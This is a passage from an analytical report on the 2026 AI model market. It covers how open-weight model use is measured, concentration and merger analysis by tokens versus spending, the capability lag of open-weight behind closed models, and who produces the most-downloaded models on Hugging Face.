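Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, warns that all the available measurements of open-weight use are "incredibly imprecise". Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open-weight models and sells research on them, relies mainly on data from OpenRouter and disclosures by three hosting start-ups, Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI. The start-ups' token volumes have grown almost exponentially, but Lambert describes some of their figures as marketing.

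Fireworks announced in November 2026 that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day for models that customers had adapted to their own needs. Lambert expects Fireworks' total, including models that customers haven't adapted, to be well above 100 trillion a day. Vercel reported that its gateway routes "tens of trillions" of tokens a month. At 40 trillion a day, Fireworks' adapted models alone would process about 1,200 trillion a month, at least twelve times as many as Vercel's gateway.

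Even if Fireworks had exaggerated by a factor of five, the adapted models it hosts would still be processing more tokens than Vercel's whole gateway. The change from 36 to 56 per cent on that gateway is good evidence about Vercel's customers, but they account for a very small part of the world's model use, and shares could be changing differently elsewhere.

Amazon and Microsoft also sell access to open-weight models through their clouds. Lambert thinks they probably have a large part of the market, but hasn't seen them publish separate figures for open-weight and closed models. If many large companies run open-weight models this way, the three start-ups' totals would greatly understate open-weight use. Use of closed models is just as hard to measure. Google publishes the number of tokens that its platform and API process, but nobody knows the size of the whole market, so Google's share can't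 be calculated.

Few good totals exist, so researchers reuse them. MIT Sloan describes a study in which Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue used OpenRouter data to estimate how much customers could save by switching to open-weight models. They extended the result to the whole market by multiplying it by Menlo's estimate of the market's size, more than $35 billion. The market-wide figure therefore depends on both data from OpenRouter's unusually price-conscious customers and an investor's estimate of total spending.

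### Claims that survive a change of basis

The conclusion that a few developers account for most paid use of models holds despite these problems, whether use is measured by tokens or spending. Four developers had 78 per cent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in July, and the four largest American developers had 89 per cent of the spending. Menlo and a16z found a similar pattern in business spending, although they disagreed about which developer led. The finding is strongest for businesses that buy models through an API and weaker for companies that run open-weight models themselves, because nobody counts their tokens.

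Open-weight models also gained ground in 2026 on every measure with comparable figures for more than one date. Their share of tokens rose on OpenRouter, Vercel and Databricks, and their share of spending rose on Vercel. The three gateways have quite different customers, so one large buyer is unlikely to explain all of these gains. The size of the gain is much less certain. In autumn 2026, open-weight models had more than 70 per cent of tokens on Vercel's gateway but about 31 per cent on Databricks'.

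OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek can each be shown to lead, depending on the measure and the source. In Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, first published in May 2026, Google led in tokens and Anthropic in spending. Anthropic has since overtaken Google in tokens as well, but DeepSeek's cheapest model processed more tokens in July than any other single model. OpenAI led in a16z's survey and had the most common model in Datadog's records.

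Whether the market appears to be concentrating also depends on whether an analyst measures tokens or spending. On Vercel's gateway, Google's share of tokens fell from nearly 40 per cent in April to under 11 per cent in July, while DeepSeek's rose from less than 1 per cent to a quarter. Over the same months, Anthropic's share of spending stayed above 60 per cent.

### From market shares to competitive effects

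Competition authorities normally define a market, calculate each firm's share and then ask whether any firm has market power. Thomas argues that when the shares can't be calculated properly, these three steps merge into a single analysis of competition, which focuses less on a firm's market share and more on how its conduct would affect prices and choices.

Under the American merger guidelines, whether a merger is presumed illegal can depend on whether market share is measured in tokens or spending. Suppose Vercel's gateway were the whole market and DeepSeek wanted to merge with Moonshot. In July, DeepSeek had 25 per cent of tokens. If Moonshot had 4 per cent, the merger would raise HHI by 200 points on the agencies' scale, to more than 2,000, and the agencies would presume it illegal. Moonshot had 2.3 per cent of spending and DeepSeek at most 6.3 per cent, so measured by spending, HHI would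 rise by less than 30 points and the agencies would not presume the merger illegal.

An analyst studying effects could instead estimate how many customers a developer would lose if it raised its price. Suppose a developer charges 1.00 for a request that costs it 0.50 to serve, and it has 100 requests. Its profit before fixed costs is 50. If it raises the price to 1.10, it earns 0.60 on each request and needs 83.3 requests to make the same profit. The increase raises profit if the developer loses less than about 17 per cent of its requests. This calculation doesn't require the size of the market, and it treats a customer who switches to a rival's API the same as one who downloads a model.

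In August, nine in ten of the teams that had been using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Vercel's gateway reduced their use of it. Kitson reports that more of them switched to Anthropic's own Opus 5, which cost about half as much per token, than to any other model. Fable 5's share of spending fell from 13.2 to 4.9 per cent, but Anthropic's total share fell by only about one percentage point. A table of market shares would show that Anthropic still led, but not that it did so partly because the closest substitute for Fable 5 was another Anthropic model.

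This approach still has the data problem. The teams that left Fable 5 used a gateway where changing models takes one line of code. A hospital that has spent a year testing a model may behave very differently. Thomas calls for more empirical research, especially surveys, but the Menlo and a16z surveys have already shown how much the results depend on who answers. A better survey would sample businesses at random, include those that run models on their own chips, and ask what they would do if their main supplier raised its price by 10 per cent.

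## How large is the leaders' advantage, and how long does it last?

Market shares can mislead when leaders change often. Suppose four developers each lead for one quarter of the year, processing 70 per cent of tokens while the other three process 10 per cent each. HHI is 0.52 in every quarter, but over the whole year each developer has 25 per cent and HHI is 0.25. The same market looks dominated by one firm in the quarterly data and evenly split in the annual data. Neither figure measures how much better the leader's model is, or how soon a rival will match it.

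The frontier gap is how far a model trails the best one, in points on a capability scale (the size of the leaders' advantage) or in months (how long it lasts).

### Entry and turnover in 2025

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of turnover. It uses daily token counts for 2025 from OpenRouter's public pages, prices going back to July 2023, and Microsoft Azure records of which models each business customer used between July 2023 and June 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Microsoft and a third was affiliated with Amazon, and both companies sell access to AI models. The 2026 journal version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, reports the same patterns in entry, prices and turnover but uses only OpenRouter data.

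From January to December 2025, the number of models that had ever appeared on OpenRouter rose from 253 to 651, and the number of developers rose from 43 to 85. The number of hosts (companies that run models for paying customers) rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. Open-weight models accounted for most of this growth. Only 10 of the 85 developers made closed models, and the number of closed-model developers had not changed since April.

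These totals are cumulative, so a developer that quits stays in the count. If ten developers entered and eight quit every year, the count would reach 50 after five years, although only ten would still be active.

Hosts compete directly because anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model. In late 2025, 14 open-weight models each had at least ten hosts, while most closed models had only one. Weighted by use, prices changed in 10.5 per cent of weekly observations for open-weight models and 0.9 per cent for closed ones. But Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host cutting its price by 10 per cent gained only about 12 per cent more tokens, even though its rivals offered the same weights. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, which may partly explain why customers didn't all switch to the cheapest one.

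Turnover among models was very fast. The ten most-used models in December 2025 had about 60 per cent of tokens, up from about 30 per cent in September and none in February, before any of them had been released. The leading developer changed too. Anthropic's share peaked at 50 per cent early in the year, Google's passed 40 per cent by mid-year, and xAI took a large share from both after releasing a cheap coding model in late August. Yet concentration stayed fairly stable, with the largest developer holding between 25 and 50 per cent throughout the year.

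Customers switch models more often than they switch developers, because many move to another model from the same developer, as Fable 5's users did on Vercel's gateway. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of rival models barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, gained users without visibly taking them from any other model. Both comparisons cover only about 20 days before and after each release, and a large customer joining OpenRouter in the same week could have distorted them.

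Concentration was also higher within particular uses than across the platform. HHI was between 0.3 and 0.5 for programming, health and marketing. For translation it was close to 0.8, the level that would result if two developers held 89 and 11 per cent of the market. A customer who needs one kind of work may therefore have fewer good alternatives than the overall figure suggests.

OpenRouter handled just under 1 per cent of the inference market, according to Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025). Azure processed about as many tokens in the second quarter of 2025 as OpenRouter did in almost the whole year. Because OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, turnover there was probably faster than elsewhere.

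### Cheaper models and loyal customers

Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models in December 2025, adjusting for benchmark scores and other features. Open-weight models cost about 87 per cent less than closed models with the same score, so closed developers could charge more than seven times as much for the same measured performance. Other versions of the calculation give discounts of 85 to 91 per cent, and the discount is usually summarised as "about 90 per cent".

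Despite this discount, open-weight models' share of OpenRouter tokens peaked at 45 per cent in August 2025 and fell to 25 per cent by December. (The paper's introduction instead puts the share below 30 per cent all year.) Benchmarks may miss differences in quality, or customers may distrust open-weight models because of privacy concerns, weak support or unfamiliar brands. Either way, the leaders' commercial advantage is larger than their lead on benchmarks.

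The discount on the best open-weight models was much smaller by September 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and cost 60 per cent as much. It was two points behind Claude Fable 5 and cost 30 per cent as much. DeepSeek raised its price for output tokens in August by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla describes as the first rise in an open-weight model's list price. Mozilla makes open-source software and campaigns for open AI, so it has an interest in the comparison, but a shrinking discount doesn't help its case.

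In the Azure records, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to about 50 per cent in mid-2025. But most of these firms still sent more than 90 per cent of their use to a single model. Demirer and colleagues interpret this pattern as experimentation.

Azure's records are weak evidence about multi-homing because they count models, not suppliers. Azure's customers mostly used OpenAI's models at the time, so a firm that tried two of them would count as using several models while depending on one developer. The records would also miss a firm's purchases of Claude through Amazon.

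*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, found that popular applications used a mix of models. However, users of a coding tool such as Cline don't all use the same model, so the tool's overall usage can include several models even if each programmer uses only one.

Even a firm that sends only 5 per cent of its requests to a second developer as an experiment has already signed a contract and adapted its software. It could therefore move the other 95 per cent fairly quickly if its main supplier raised prices.

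### The price and performance frontier

The OECD's June 2026 brief counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of active models rose from 22 to 453 over the same period. The number of developers at what the brief calls the AI Economic Frontier rose from two to eight over three years, and models typically stayed there for only a few months.

A model is on this frontier if no other model performs at least as well for less money. Suppose model A scores 90 and costs 10, B scores 80 and costs 4, C scores 78 and costs 5, and D scores 50 and costs 0.1. A, B and D are on the frontier, but C is not, because B scores higher and costs less. D counts as much as A, although nobody who needs a score of 90 could use it. The rise from two firms to eight therefore shows more competition across the whole range of prices, but not necessarily to build the best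 model.

The OECD also finds that quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. Other estimates are much larger. Demirer and colleagues report that the price of models as good as GPT-4 fell a thousandfold in two years, and Mozilla reports a 60-fold fall in 45 months. These estimates follow the cheapest model at a fixed level of performance, whereas the OECD's index covers the whole market. The OECD's figure is therefore a better guide to prices in general, while the others are a better guide for customers who were content with GPT-4's performance and always chose the cheapest model.

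Prices can fall even when competition is weak. Demirer and colleagues, in the journal version of their study as quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, attribute the fall to better model design, more efficient hardware and competition. The first two would lower prices even under a monopoly. In the textbook market used earlier, where the price is 100 minus the quantity sold, a monopolist whose unit cost fell from 40 to 10 would maximize its profit by cutting its price from 70 to 55.

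### The gap between closed and open-weight models

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 ECI points and four months behind the best closed one. Epoch AI's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was about 7 points and three months.

The four-month figure relies on a lenient test of catching up. Epoch AI resamples the benchmark scores many times and recalculates each model's ECI. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, but it could still pass this test.

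The average lag is six months if the open-weight model's own score has to be higher. A six-month lag seems more consistent with an 8-point gap, because OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Later estimates include Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which measured how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.2's successor on cybersecurity, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

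| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test); 8 ECI points |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed; general capability on 1 September | 4.4 months; 5 ECI points |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo | 93 days and 177 days |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall and on cybersecurity | About 6 months and 4 months |
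| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

In late 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly three to seven months behind the leaders, depending on the task and the test. The methods differ too much between rows to show a trend, but AISI reports that the gap on its own tests has narrowed from 6–10 months for earlier open-weight models.

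Comparisons over several years are harder still. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is suited to the models of a particular period. An old test that every good model passes shows no gap, even if the leaders have pulled far ahead on harder work.

A lag in months is also difficult to picture. Mozilla converts it into task length, using data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled person needs, before a model fails at it half the time. If that length doubles at a steady rate, the leader's advantage is

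ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag / doubling time)

Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can do doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so the best closed model can do tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model can. When the best closed model can do 12-hour tasks half the time, the best open-weight model can do tasks of about 7 hours at the same success rate. If task length doubled every 3 months, the same lag would raise the ratio to about 2.8, and the open-weight model could do tasks of only a little over 4 hours. The leaders' advantage can therefore grow when progress speeds up, even if followers stay the same number of months behind.

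Mozilla also finds that open-weight models' task length has been doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. This prediction is fragile because it extends two short trends and relies on what Mozilla calls a simplified reproduction of METR's calculation.

A single lag figure also hides large differences between tasks. In Mozilla's comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly matched the best closed model on command-line tasks, scoring 88.3 against 88.8. On professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, so judges would prefer Fable's work about 63 per cent of the time. At finding several facts in an extremely long text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 per cent. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture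 assembly.

Many customers don't need the best model. In December 2025, the best model on OpenRouter scored above 0.7 on Artificial Analysis' index, but 90 per cent of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. A lead of a few months matters most in work such as difficult programming, where customers notice the improvement, and much less in translation.

### Models that most people cannot use

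All these estimates exclude models that outsiders can't test. Epoch AI includes a model only if it has enough public benchmark scores, and it warns that leading developers don't always release their most capable models. It also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Both problems make the gap look smaller than it is.

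In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 150 organisations a preview of Mythos, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*. The public got Fable 5, which has the same underlying model, in June. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began, so those organisations had an unusually large advantage for about two months.

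In November, Anthropic released new versions of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos on the same day. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users. Mythos 5.2 doesn't have those safeguards and is limited to authorised organisations, as Gangwar reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026). Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access.

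There may be no practical difference between Fable and Mythos for drafting a contract, but a security team testing whether a flaw in its own software is exploitable may get an answer only from Mythos. This gap depends on the customer and the task, so it can't be described as a lag in months. Restricting access to Mythos may be justified, since the same answer could help a criminal, but Anthropic still decides which defenders get the stronger tool.

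Mozilla notes that testers scored Fable 5 as a deployed system with fallbacks, meaning that another model can answer when the safeguards block a request. The score therefore describes what the public can use, and may understate what the underlying model can do.

Nobody outside the leading developers knows how far ahead their unreleased models are. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, gives it to selected partners in March and releases it to everyone in May, and an open-weight model matches it in September. Public data would show a lag of four months, but the developer's own staff would have had the capability eight months before users of open-weight models. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, a four-month lead is a 1.7-fold advantage and an eight-month lead is a 2.7-fold advantage.

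### Is rapid turnover only an early phase?

Turnover and entry could both be temporary. The OECD notes that competition has eroded before in search engines and social media and, citing Beraja and Buera's *The life-cycle of concentrated industries* (2026), says the same could happen in AI if authorities don't protect competition along the whole supply chain. The reasons it gives why early leaders might pull away include learning from users' data, customers who find it hard to leave, models that help build their successors, and preferential access to the best models. For these it draws on Korinek and Vipra and on Hagiu and Wright's *Artificial intelligence and competition policy* (2025), among others.

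Whether newcomers reach the frontier and stay there matters more than how many there are, because both sides expect many firms to enter a young industry. The evidence on this is mixed. The number of developers on the OECD's frontier has grown, but the number of closed developers on OpenRouter stopped growing in April 2025, which Demirer and colleagues see as a sign of a maturing market. xAI took a large share of OpenRouter's tokens within weeks of releasing one good model, though it had far more money for chips than an ordinary start-up.

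Pricing offers some evidence that competition is still strong. In 2025, closed models usually kept their launch price, and their successors cost about the same. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a lower price than Fable 5.1's. But one price cut could reflect lower costs as easily as pressure from rivals.

The stable lag of open-weight models is stronger evidence. If early leaders were already pulling further ahead, followers should be falling further behind, and public tests don't show that. But public tests could miss some of the proposed mechanisms. If developers' best internal models speed up their own research, as Korinek and Vipra suggest, the advantage would appear first in models that nobody else can test. The lag behind those internal models could double even if the lag behind public models stayed at four months.

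Customer lock-in is easier to observe, and there are early signs of it. Most firms in the Azure data relied on one model, and Claude Sonnet users mostly moved to the next Claude Sonnet. Fradkin suggests a possible outcome between constant turnover and monopoly. New models appear too often for any developer to always have the best one, but customers' preferences differ, so several developers can each keep loyal customers and charge them more than cost. Concentration would then stay high without a single winner, much as it did on OpenRouter in 2025.

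The case for later consolidation would strengthen if the OECD's count of frontier developers started to fall, or if open-weight models fell further behind over several rounds of releases. The count had risen to eight by April 2026, and in December Raschka put the better of the two open-weight models only 93 days behind.

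## Who makes the open-weight models that people download?

If the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading models, it matters who keeps making them. Most developers who publish model weights do so on Hugging Face, so most of the evidence comes from that site's download counts.

The broadest study, by Longpre and colleagues, covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. They combined Hugging Face's internal weekly records with information about each model, such as who uploaded it and where that organisation has its headquarters. The site doesn't reliably record some details, such as how developers trained a model, so they paid trained annotators to look these up for the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. This came to 2,875 models in all, which account for about half of all downloads.

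### Two filters

The first filter counts at most one download per user per day for each model. If a company's test program downloads a model every hour for 30 days, the raw count is 720 and the filtered count is 30. Someone who downloads a model by hand on 30 different days also counts 30 times. This is intentional, because downloading on many days is often the best available sign of continued use.

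The second filter counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. The daily limit doesn't remove downloads by forgotten programs that fetch the same model every day for years, and models from before 2023 have a disproportionate number of these. The second filter also removes some real use, such as downloads by a hospital that still relies on a model it tested in 2021. In a revised version of the study, Longpre and colleagues tried a six-month age limit and no age limit. Concentration still fell and then rose again, but without an age limit, old models for classifying and indexing text and images had much more weight.

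The age filter also lets in some old models, because it uses the upload date and people sometimes upload old models again. Two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, are among the ten most downloaded models "created" between August 2024 and August 2025. Together they account for 3.5 per cent of downloads, more than the 2.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, the top-ranked model.

### Three periods

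Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 per cent of downloads, and the top 100 developers had more than 90 per cent. At the start of 2021, HHI was about 0.3 for developers and 0.6 for countries. (Longpre and colleagues list the two figures in the opposite order, but HHI for developers can't exceed 0.36 if the top three have at most 60 per cent of downloads.) About three-quarters of downloads were of models that convert text into numbers a search engine can compare, or sort it into categories such as spam and not spam, rather than generate text.

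Stable Diffusion brought many hobbyists into making open-weight models. They could teach it a new artistic style by training a small add-on file, which costs far less than training a whole model, and thousands of them shared the results. Models of its type rose from less than 1 per cent of downloads to 20 per cent within a year. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20 per cent to more than half. Concentration, measured by both HHI and the top ten's share, fell, most steeply in early 2024.

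Concentration started to rise again in 2025, as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models together took 14 per cent of the final year's downloads, but the rise was small compared with the earlier fall. The ten largest developers in that year had shares of between 2.2 and 16.4 per cent, and the squares of those shares add up to 0.046. The rest of the market, 47 per cent, can add at most 0.47 × 0.022 ≈ 0.010, because no other developer had a share above 2.2 per cent. HHI was therefore between 0.046 and 0.057, equivalent to about 20 equal developers, compared with three or four in early 2021. This comparison is rough because the largest "developer", lmstudio-community, repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers, and crediting the original developers would change HHI.

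The Gini coefficient followed the same course, but it is less informative here because downloads are always extremely unequal across models. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article about Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, gives figures for all 2.96 million models then on the site. The top 1.5 per cent of models had 99.2 per cent of downloads, so the Gini was at least 0.977. Excluding the 85.6 per cent of models with fewer than 200 downloads, as Longpre and colleagues do, lowers that minimum to about 0.89.

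### From companies to individuals, and from the United States to China

Among the most popular models, companies' share of downloads has fallen by almost half.

| Type of developer | To 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Unaffiliated users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
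| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

Most of this change had happened by 2023, and it doesn't mean that individuals now train large models at home. One of the most successful uploads by an individual is adetailer, a set of small models that find faces and hands in a picture so that other software can redraw them. It had 2.9 per cent of downloads over the whole period, level with Google's BERT.

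Models from the United States made up more than 60 per cent of downloads before late 2022 but only 15.8 per cent in the final year, when Chinese models made up 17.1 per cent. China's gain would account for less than half of the American loss even if its share had started at zero. About 58 per cent of the final year's downloads were of models from individuals or international online groups, which Longpre and colleagues don't assign to any country.

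If models without a country are left out of Longpre and colleagues' data, China's share of downloads rises from 17 to 40 per cent. This may explain why other figures for China are much higher. Hugging Face's spring report (2026), for example, put Chinese models at 41 per cent of the past year's downloads. The two sources cover different periods, so the close match may be partly a coincidence.

### Language models only

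*The ATOM Report*, from April 2026, covers a much narrower group of about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. It excludes image generators and models that only classify or index text, because small specialised models can dominate download counts without much effect on technological progress. One of its two authors, Nathan Lambert, also runs the ATOM Project, which argues for more American open-weight models, and evidence of a Chinese lead supports that argument.

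By March 2026, Chinese open-weight models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. A year earlier, American models led with 177 million, followed by Chinese models with 97 million and European models with 65 million. Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025, and their lead grew from 23 million downloads at the start of August to 428 million in March.

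Lambert and his co-author, Florian Brand, changed their method just as this gap opened. They removed suspicious spikes from the data up to July 2025 but used unfiltered counts from August onwards. If automated programs fetched Chinese models more often than American ones after that, the lead is overstated. The change in method is unlikely to explain the whole lead, since Chinese models also gained on OpenRouter.

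Most of the Chinese lead comes from Alibaba, whose Qwen models had 942 million downloads, or 82 per cent of the Chinese total. Meta's Llama had 476 million, far more than all other Chinese models combined. In February 2026, Qwen had 153.6 million downloads, compared with 71.2 million for eight other leading developers combined. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month, which may have exaggerated the difference, but Qwen was also ahead in December, by 87.5 million to 61.3 million. The December comparison covered Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax, but not Google.

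Small models account for much of Qwen's lead. Six Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer were downloaded about as many times in February as all the models from six rival developers. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek leads with 47 per cent of downloads.

To compare models of different sizes, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth most downloaded model in its size class, at the same number of days after release:

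relative adoption = model's downloads after t days / tenth-ranked model's downloads after t days

For models with 1 to 5 billion parameters, the tenth-ranked model had about 1.5 million downloads after 60 days. Qwen3.5-4B had 6.3 million, so it scored about 4. OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS 120B scored about 20 after 180 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 never reached 1. By this measure, the best American models are more popular than the national totals suggest.

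### Why the two studies disagree

The ATOM totals imply a much more concentrated market than Longpre and colleagues' data, although both studies use data from the same site. Qwen has 46 per cent of downloads and Llama 23 per cent, and their squared shares add up to 0.27. American models other than Llama have 12 per cent between them and Chinese models other than Qwen have 10 per cent, so no other developer can have more than 12 per cent, and HHI is between 0.27 and 0.31. In Longpre and colleagues' final year, HHI for developers was only about 0.05.

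Qwen's share of downloads is ten times as large in one study as in the other, probably mostly because the studies counted different models. Longpre and colleagues found that text generators made up 20 per cent of downloads among popular models in 2025. If all of Qwen's downloads were of text generators, its 4.6 per cent of downloads across the whole site would be about 23 per cent of text-generator downloads.

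The rest of the difference, a factor of two, could have several causes. *The ATOM Report* counts every request for a model's files, so the test program that fetches a model every hour for 30 days counts 720 times, not 30. This favours small models, which programmers often use in automated tests. The report's list leaves out most of the repackaged copies that give lmstudio-community a large share in the other study. Its data also run seven months longer, during which Qwen grew quickly.

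The ATOM figures better describe the market for a company choosing a language model to build on, because an image generator can't replace a language model such as Qwen. Longpre and colleagues' figures are better for judging how many people and organisations contribute to open-weight AI of any kind.

### Models in scientific papers

The use of language models in published research provides a check that doesn't depend on downloads. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models. It then used trained classifiers to remove false matches (such as "Solar" referring to energy rather than the model SOLAR), passing mentions, and statements that a chatbot had helped write the paper. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that had used or studied a language model. The classifier that separated use from mention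 was right about 89 per cent of the time.

About 40 per cent of these papers used only one family of models. The single-family papers are the best evidence of what researchers prefer, because a paper that compares many models will include some that its authors would never choose for other work. The share of single-family papers using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9 per cent in 2023 to 44.2 per cent in the first half of 2026. By then, 44.0 per cent used an open-weight family, including 22.0 per cent that used Qwen, 8.6 per cent that used Llama and 3.0 per cent that used DeepSeek.

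Among the papers that chose an open-weight family, these figures give an HHI between 0.29 and 0.32, almost the same as for ATOM's downloads. Qwen has about half of the total in both. This agreement is good evidence that Qwen's lead is real, because a test program that downloads a model thousands of times doesn't increase the number of papers that use it.

Much of Qwen's lead in science comes from China. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1 per cent of single-family papers with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2 per cent of papers with no known link to China. For other open-weight models, the figures were 15.0 and 18.5 per cent. Researchers in China therefore seem to prefer Chinese models rather than open-weight models in general. However, Dunivin could find the authors' countries for only about 40 per cent of the 2026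 papers that used Qwen alone. Papers also appear months after the research, so they can't yet reflect the newest models.

### What download counts miss

Hugging Face's public counter records a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, calls this a "very noisy metric" but still the best available. The count may be getting noisier, because coding agents have started to fetch models themselves, according to news.baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026).

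Downloads can also understate use, because a hosting company needs to download a model only once. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash reached 27 per cent of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter within about a month of its release, without a comparable rise in downloads.

Both errors make small models look more important relative to large ones. Automated tests mostly inflate the counts for small models. Hosted use, which the counts miss, is mostly of large models, because few people have the hardware to run one themselves. Download counts therefore probably overstate Qwen's importance relative to DeepSeek's.

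Developers may also download a model only to try it. In a 2026 survey that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 79 per cent of developers used open-weight models and 71 per cent used closed ones, but open-weight models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributes this gap to a lack of good tools for running open-weight models.

Hugging Face's figures leave out ModelScope, a Chinese site that also hosts models, so they may understate use in China. Longpre and colleagues' data also exclude models that developers deleted or made private before the researchers collected the data.

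### Qwen's growing lead and Meta's return

Qwen's lead has continued to grow. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, cites Hugging Face figures of about 2.05 billion downloads for Qwen, 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026 up to the summer. Qwen's figure is nearly the total that Longpre and colleagues counted for all developers over five years, probably partly because they limited how many downloads they counted per user each day and partly because use has grown.

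Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads. Fortune (2026) reported that this total covered the previous six months, but CCPIT describes it as a cumulative total across all platforms. The cumulative reading fits the other data better. Qwen had fewer than 800 million downloads in the ATOM data before February 2026, and adding most of those to Hugging Face's 2.05 billion gives a little under 3 billion.

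By the end of November, Chinese models held most of the top places in Hugging Face's popularity ranking (凤凰网, *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月*, 2026). Qwen3.8-27B received nearly 19,000 likes in less than three months. Likes measure attention, though, and a model that many people like may be too big for most of them to run.

Meta, whose Llama models once led in downloads, returned to open-weight releases in 2026. In August it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face (2026) recommends for running on a user's own computer. On 15 October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters. The ranking in the title is Meta's own assessment.

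Muse Spark Open is unlikely to change Meta's position in downloads much, however good it is. According to 华尔街见闻, models with more than 100 billion parameters account for only 1 per cent of Hugging Face downloads of models whose size is known. DeepSeek-R1, the most downloaded model with more than 250 billion parameters in the ATOM data, had 24.8 million downloads 16 months after its release. If Muse Spark Open did as well, it would add about 11 per cent to the 227 million downloads that Meta's models had received by the summer. Some of its downloads will also count towards other accounts, because firms offer repackaged copies, such as Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*. Muse Glimmer, which far more people can run, has a better chance of raising Meta's total.

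The larger model could still affect prices. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models can limit what closed developers charge without winning much market share. A customer could get a discount from a closed developer by threatening to switch to Muse Spark Open, and so benefit from Meta's release without downloading it.

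## Does fine-tuning make developers less dependent on a few base models?

A company can download an open-weight model and train it further on its own data to produce a model nobody else has. Whether this disperses capability depends on what the company gains control over and what it still needs from the base model's developer.

### What a derivative inherits

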